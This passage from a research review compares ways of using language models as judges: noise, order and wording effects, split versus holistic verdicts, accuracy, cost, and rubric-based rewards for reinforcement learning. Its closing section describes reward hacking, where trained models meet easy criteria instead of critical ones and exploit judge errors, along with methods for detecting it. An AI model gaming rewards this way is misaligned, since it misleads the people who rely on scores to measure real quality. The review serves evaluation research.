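This noise can easily hide small differences between models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates noise floors of 0.41 to 1.24 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, for benchmarks in which judges score one answer at a time against a rubric. The median improvement researchers had reported on such benchmarks was 0.28 points. The paper attributes the noise more to the scoring method than to the judges, because LLM judges were more consistent with themselves than human experts were under the same design. Stureborg and colleagues found a lower alpha for repeated GPT-4 scores (0.587) than for human experts (0.659), but this doesn't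 contradict the paper's finding, because the GPT-4 figure measures one judge's agreement with itself, while the human figure measures different people's agreement with one another.

Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman and two co-authors, 2026) audited 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgements, and reports that judges could be highly consistent between runs and still have severe position bias. The same would be true of self-preference, since a judge that always picked its own answer would be perfectly repeatable.

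### Order, wording and scale

The order of the answers, of the criteria and of the permitted verdicts can each affect a result. Saha and colleagues' test with Llama 2 70B gives the best evidence that separate calls reduce sensitivity to the order of the answers. Rao and Callison-Burch shuffle the permitted verdicts for each criterion. This turns a constant bias towards one position into random variation, which largely averages out over many verdicts, though it doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. A developer who keeps all the criteria in one prompt could shuffle their order for the same reason, but the later scores would still be anchored on the first.

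The order in which a system applies a judge's verdicts can change the result. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a system that sorts models' mistakes into types by running tests in sequence and keeping the first type that fits. About half of the mistakes (50.1%) fitted more than one type. Swapping the order of two tests changed the most common type for 11 of 12 models, without any new verdicts from the judge. A rubric that counts every criterion avoids this problem.

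The wording of the instructions mostly affects how strict a judge is. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers as correct or incorrect. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, but overall accuracy seldom changed much, since a stricter judge accepts fewer wrong answers and rejects more correct ones. The change in strictness could still distort a measure of self-preference. A very lenient judge can't have an HSPP ratio far above 1, so stricter wording could raise the ratio by revealing a preference the judge already had.

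When Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, changing only the rating scale shifted their measured bias by up to 0.93 points. A finer scale isn't always better. When Stureborg and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 100, their judges favored round numbers such as 90 and 95 and almost never went below 60. GPT-4's average agreement with experts was highest on a scale of 1 to 10, at 0.428, compared with 0.339 on 1 to 5 and 0.383 on 1 to 100. *Ask Which, Not How Good* concludes that improving the rubric and scale is a cheaper way to reduce noise than adding questions or judges, and that researchers rarely try it.

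### When splitting steadies the result

If a judge makes five forced choices, and each independently has a 13.6% chance of reversing on a rerun, the chance that the overall winner changes depends on how close the first vote was.

| First vote | Chance that a second run changes the winner |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2% |
| 4 to 1 | 8% |
| 3 to 2 | 28% |

A single holistic verdict with the same instability would change 13.6% of the time. Splitting the verdict into five choices therefore makes the result more stable when one answer wins on nearly every dimension, but less stable when the vote is close. Close votes should be common in Yang and colleagues' equal-quality pairs. If the five choices always reversed together, as they might in a judge with a strong halo effect, the figure would be 13.6% in every row.

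For yes/no criteria, the repeatability of the overall result depends on how the verdicts are combined. Suppose each verdict independently has a 5% chance of changing between runs. If an answer must meet all ten criteria to pass, an answer that passed once has only a 60% chance of passing again (0.95¹⁰). With 40 criteria, the chance is 13%.

A percentage score becomes steadier as the number of criteria grows. If results on individual criteria change independently and are equally likely to change in either direction, the score typically moves by about 7 percentage points between runs with ten criteria and by 3.5 points with 40. However, adding criteria doesn't reduce an error that all of them share, such as extra leniency after a change of wording.

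Yes/no checks seem to help different judges agree. Rao and Callison-Burch cite CheckEval, which replaces ratings with yes/no checklists, as having raised agreement. The judges in Prosa ranked models much more similarly with yes/no criteria than with scores from 1 to 10. Neither result shows that the verdicts on separate criteria are independent, because judges that share a general impression of an answer would also agree.

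## What splitting does to accuracy and expense

Several studies have compared split and holistic judgements on the same answers, with conflicting results about which is more accurate. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers split and what they counted as correct.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared four ways of checking an answer against a reference text that contains the correct answer. The judge labeled each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

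In the holistic design, the judge applied a rubric that named qualities such as correctness and completeness, without splitting the answer or the reference. In the split-answer design, the judge listed the claims in the answer and checked each against the reference. In the split-reference design, it listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the answer covered each one. The last design did both. Every design used a single call.

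Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and paired each question with two answers, one of which was an exact copy of the reference answer. For TruthfulQA, the other answer was wrong, typically a common misconception. For ASQA, whose questions can be read in several ways, the other answer covered only the first half of the readings. For QAMPARI, whose questions have a list of correct answers, it gave only the first half of the list. The table shows the percentage of the 400 answers in each dataset that the judges labelled correctly.

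| Dataset | Judge | Holistic | Split answer | Split reference | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 93.0 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
| ASQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0 | 77.8 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 72.0 | 56.5 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8 | 55.0 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
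| QAMPARI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 92.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| QAMPARI | Gemini Flash Lite | 99.3 | 95.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |

On ASQA, splitting the answer made the judges 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than they were with the holistic rubric, and it used more tokens. This range includes a fourth judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Zhang tested only with answer splitting and the holistic rubric. Splitting the reference made the other three judges 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than with the holistic rubric and used 28% to 29% more tokens.

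Splitting an answer into claims can miss omissions because the list contains only what the answer includes. In one example, the reference gives 28 July 1923 as the start of construction on the Sydney Harbour Bridge and 26 October 1928 as the start of work on the arch. The incomplete answer gives only the 1923 date. When Opus split the answer, it labelled it supported because the only date it had to check was correct. It detected the omission when it used the holistic rubric or split the reference. GPT-4.1 identified 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the answer, 46.5% when it used the holistic rubric, and 87% when it split the reference.

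The prompts may have contributed to the gap, because the holistic rubric included completeness but the main split-answer prompt did not. Zhang therefore tried a split-answer prompt that included it. On a sample of 50 ASQA answers, Opus still scored 78% with that prompt, compared with 88% to 94% with three versions of the holistic prompt.

Wrong answers on TruthfulQA make false claims, so checking the claims can find the mistake. One wrong answer states that you have to drive on the right, but according to the reference, it depends on the country. Opus rated this answer partially supported with the holistic rubric, but correctly rated it unsupported when it split the answer into claims. Splitting was at least as accurate as the holistic rubric for all four judges, and clearly more accurate for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6.

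On ASQA, splitting both texts was less accurate than splitting the reference alone, and it used 71% to 74% more tokens than the holistic rubric.

The large advantage of splitting the reference depends on what counts as correct. Zhang made the incomplete answers by leaving out parts of the reference, and a judge that splits the reference checks for such omissions. Zhang also personally relabelled 60 of the answers by whether they were factually correct. Nine incomplete ASQA answers changed from partially supported to supported. One of them correctly gave 6 December 1865 as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment, but left out the amendment's passage, which the reference also covers.

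This reversed the order of the designs. With the original labels, splitting the reference was the best of the three designs (55 to 59 correct out of 60, depending on the judge) and splitting the answer was the worst (48 to 53). With Zhang's labels, splitting the answer was best (54 or 55) and splitting the reference was worst (50 to 52). The holistic rubric got only one or two fewer correct than splitting the answer, and Zhang's labels come from one person who may have known the judges' verdicts. The check is too small to show which design is best in general, but it shows that the ranking can change with the definition of a good response.

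Splitting the reference also made judges strict about ordinary answers. Opus and Sonnet wrote 100 full answers to ASQA questions, and judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of them as complete. Nobody had checked these answers, so some probably were incomplete.

### One call for each criterion

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether separate calls make a judge more accurate. Their judges gave a verdict on every criterion in both arrangements, so the test did not compare separate calls with a holistic verdict. They ran three judges on nine sets of human-rated texts, including chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies, for a total of 27 comparisons.

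In 16 of the 27 comparisons, a single call and separate calls were equally accurate to within five percentage points. Seven comparisons were inconclusive, and four showed a clear difference. The two largest differences favoured the single call, which raised accuracy on the essays from 14.1% to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 29.8% to 35.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Separate calls were more accurate by 5.3 points for Luna on answers to everyday questions, and by 4.5 points for Gemini on ratings of assistants' replies. Only the two essay results remained significant in the main analysis after a correction for the number of comparisons.

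The essay scores were so low because the judges marked much more harshly than the human raters. Luna's marks were on average 1.28 levels too low with separate calls and 1.05 with a single call, so much of its gain may come from marking less harshly. Without the essays, moving to a single call changed the judges' overall accuracy by between −0.7 and +1.2 points, and none of these changes was clear. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so model updates could also explain some of the differences.

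Separate calls may still make verdicts less dependent on answer order, as they did in Saha and colleagues' test, but they don't seem to make current judges more accurate in general.

### Sub-questions compared with a single verdict

*SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026), a study by researchers at Apple, makes a more direct comparison. It used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with the better answer labelled. A judge first gave a single verdict on each of 1,985 pairs. It then turned its mistakes into conditional sub-questions, such as "if the request is for code, which response handles errors better?" (an invented example). Software sorted these into 25 groups. For each new pair, the judge selected the relevant groups, answered their questions and chose the response with more votes.

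This should give splitting a good chance, because the questions target each judge's own weaknesses. The test compared splitting with a holistic judge that used chain of thought, on another 1,000 pairs.

| Judge | Holistic accuracy | Split accuracy | Tied votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

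Gemini 2.5 Flash was about as accurate when it split the judgement as when it judged holistically, but the other two judges were significantly less accurate when they split it. The abstract reports near-parity without limiting the claim to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Both accuracy columns leave out the pairs on which the split vote tied. This favors the split method, because the holistic judge still chose correctly in 67% to 70% of those pairs. If a developer settled ties by coin toss, the gap would be about 1.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.3 points for each of the others.

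The overall figures also combine large gains with large losses. On requests that a model should refuse, explicit questions about safety raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5%. On harmless requests that merely look dangerous, the judge wrongly applied the safety questions, and its accuracy fell by 27% relative to the holistic verdict.

Chen, Han and colleagues collect other cases in which splitting did worse than the alternative or only slightly better. When Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o simple model-written rubrics for JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, its accuracy fell from 55.6% to 42.9%. Jayarao and colleagues found that guiding the judge with a rubric improved results only marginally and took more than eight times the computation. On legal tasks in JudgmentBench, rubric scores correlated at 0.150 with the ranking by quality, compared with 0.908 for pairwise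 comparison. Splitting may not explain the whole difference, because pairwise comparison also lets the judge see two answers side by side.

### Missing dimensions, wrong weights and the whole answer

A split judgement can go wrong even when the judge answers every question correctly, because the list of questions may leave out something that matters, as Zhang's split-answer design left out completeness. Model-written lists seem especially prone to gaps. According to Chen, Han and colleagues, these lists concentrate on surface features such as format and length and often neglect whether a task is feasible or safe. On one benchmark of 1,147 difficult comparisons, replacing model-written criteria with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%.

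The list may also be complete but give the dimensions the wrong weights. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child. One answer gives the correct dose in a few plain words. The other is better written and more detailed, but gives a dangerous dose. The judge scores both fairly:

| Dimension | Correct dose | Dangerous dose |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 8 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 9 | 3 |
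| Depth | 7 | 9 |
| Logic | 8 | 9 |
| Clarity | 7 | 10 |
| Mean | 7.8 | 8.0 |

The dangerous answer has the higher mean and would also win a majority vote by four to one. If the other four dimensions are weighted equally, the correct answer has the higher average once accuracy's weight rises from 20% to more than about 23%. At a weight of 50%, the correct answer averages 8.25 and the dangerous one 6.125.

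No single set of weights suits every request. Weighting factual accuracy heavily would make little sense for a poem, for example. A holistic judge can adjust the weights to the request, but the same freedom lets it favour its own answers, so fixing the weights may reduce both favouritism and the judge's accuracy. A developer could instead keep equal weights and add a rule that an answer with a dangerous error always loses.

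Dimensions that predict nothing can also weaken the overall score. Chen, Han and colleagues describe a study in which some rubric dimensions were strongly related to whether customers bought something and others hardly at all, so averaging them together diluted the useful scores.

Some qualities belong only to the whole answer. A plan for a day in Rome might describe each stop accurately and clearly, yet allow only ten minutes to cross the city between two of them. A rubric could include a question about whether the timings fit together, but someone would have to think of it first, and the judge would have to consider the whole plan again to answer it. Lee and colleagues found this problem with code and reasoning. Their sub-questions could not establish whether a program would run or whether a derivation was correct from beginning to end, and this was the main cause of lost accuracy on those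 tasks.

### What the extra verdicts cost

A holistic comparison takes two calls, one for each order of the answers. Judging five dimensions separately in both orders takes ten. For the 1,311 equal-quality pairs on which Yang and colleagues tested LongCat, that would mean 13,110 calls instead of 2,622.

However, the number of calls is a poor guide to the bill, because developers usually pay by the token, and tokens the model writes cost more than tokens it reads. Suppose the question and the two answers take up 1,000 tokens, each instruction to the judge adds 50, and written tokens cost five times as much as those read. The table shows the cost relative to a holistic verdict, first when the judge writes one letter per verdict and then when it writes 300 tokens of reasoning and conclusion.

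| Arrangement | Calls | Cost with one letter per verdict | Cost with 300 tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holistic verdict | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Five verdicts in one prompt | 2 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Five verdicts in separate prompts | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Putting the questions in one prompt saves most of the extra cost if the judge writes almost nothing, because the judge reads the answers only once in each order. It saves much less if the judge reasons about each dimension, because writing then makes up most of the cost. The prompt that Yang and colleagues printed would be cheaper still, since it adds instructions but the judge still answers with a single letter.

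Rao and Callison-Burch measured the difference between the last two arrangements, although their judges scored one text at a time. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests (5,003 instead of 1,021) but cost only 1.82 times as much for Luna ($1.84 instead of $1.01), 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges explained every criterion in both arrangements, and their output accounted for more than half the cost. Providers also charge less for text repeated from an earlier request. Without that discount, Luna's separate calls would have cost 2.36 times as much as its single calls.

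Putting all the criteria in one prompt can keep a large benchmark cheap. Malaquias Junior and colleagues do this for Prosa, whose final version has 8,408 criteria for 981 conversations. Evaluating one model costs about $2.10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The method in *SESSE*, by contrast, takes about 282 calls for each pair when each group has ten questions, while the holistic judge takes one. Two questions per group were enough for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that still means dozens of calls for slightly lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues recommend the method mainly to developers who need to see why the judge chose an answer.

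Writing good criteria can take far more work than applying them. Chen, Han and colleagues report that one benchmark for research reports took more than 2,800 hours of human work to produce about 2,600 criteria, or more than an hour for each. A benchmark needs this work only once because it can reuse the criteria for every model it tests, but a developer who wants criteria written for each new request has to repeat the work every time.

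### Rewards for separate criteria

Developers also use criteria to train models. In reinforcement learning, the judge can mark each criterion, and a formula turns the marks into a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard version:

reward = (sum of *w* × *s* over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights).

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *s* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight. If the result is below 0 or above 1, the formula replaces it with the nearer of those two limits. The alternative is to show the judge the whole list of criteria and have it give one overall score.

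Some evidence suggests that separate criteria make better rewards. Chen, Han and colleagues cite work in which checklists consistently did better than reward models that give a single score. They also describe an experiment on choosing training examples for a model that handles images and text. Choosing examples with a rubric raised the model's benchmark scores substantially, while choosing them by outcome alone made the model worse.

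But a higher reward doesn't always mean a better answer. Under the standard formula, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose the critical criterion has a weight of 4 and six easy ones have a weight of 1 each. An answer that meets the critical criterion and one of the easy ones scores 0.5, while an answer that meets only the six easy ones scores 0.6. Training can push a model towards the second kind of answer. If the model meets the critical criterion in only 30% of attempts, trying for it adds 0.12 to the reward on average, but two easy criteria that it can always meet add 0.2.

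One way to prevent this is to treat a group of criteria as a single item that counts only if the answer meets all of them. If the critical criterion is in the same group as the easy ones, an answer that misses it gets no reward for the others either.

A model can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect this. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to requests unlike those in training. The researchers track how much higher the training judge's scores are, and the share of criteria that it marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. This could also help detect self-preference, because a judge from another family is less likely to favor the training judge's style. A gap between the judges might only mean that the training judge is lenient, so a gap that grows during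 training is more worrying than one present from the start.

Better judging does not fix an incomplete rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they compared answers without it. The rubric rewarded completeness and explicit coverage more directly than it penalised wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors, so the trained model could improve its score while getting worse in those respects. Length bias is unlikely to explain the preference for the original, since it would normally favour the wordier answers.
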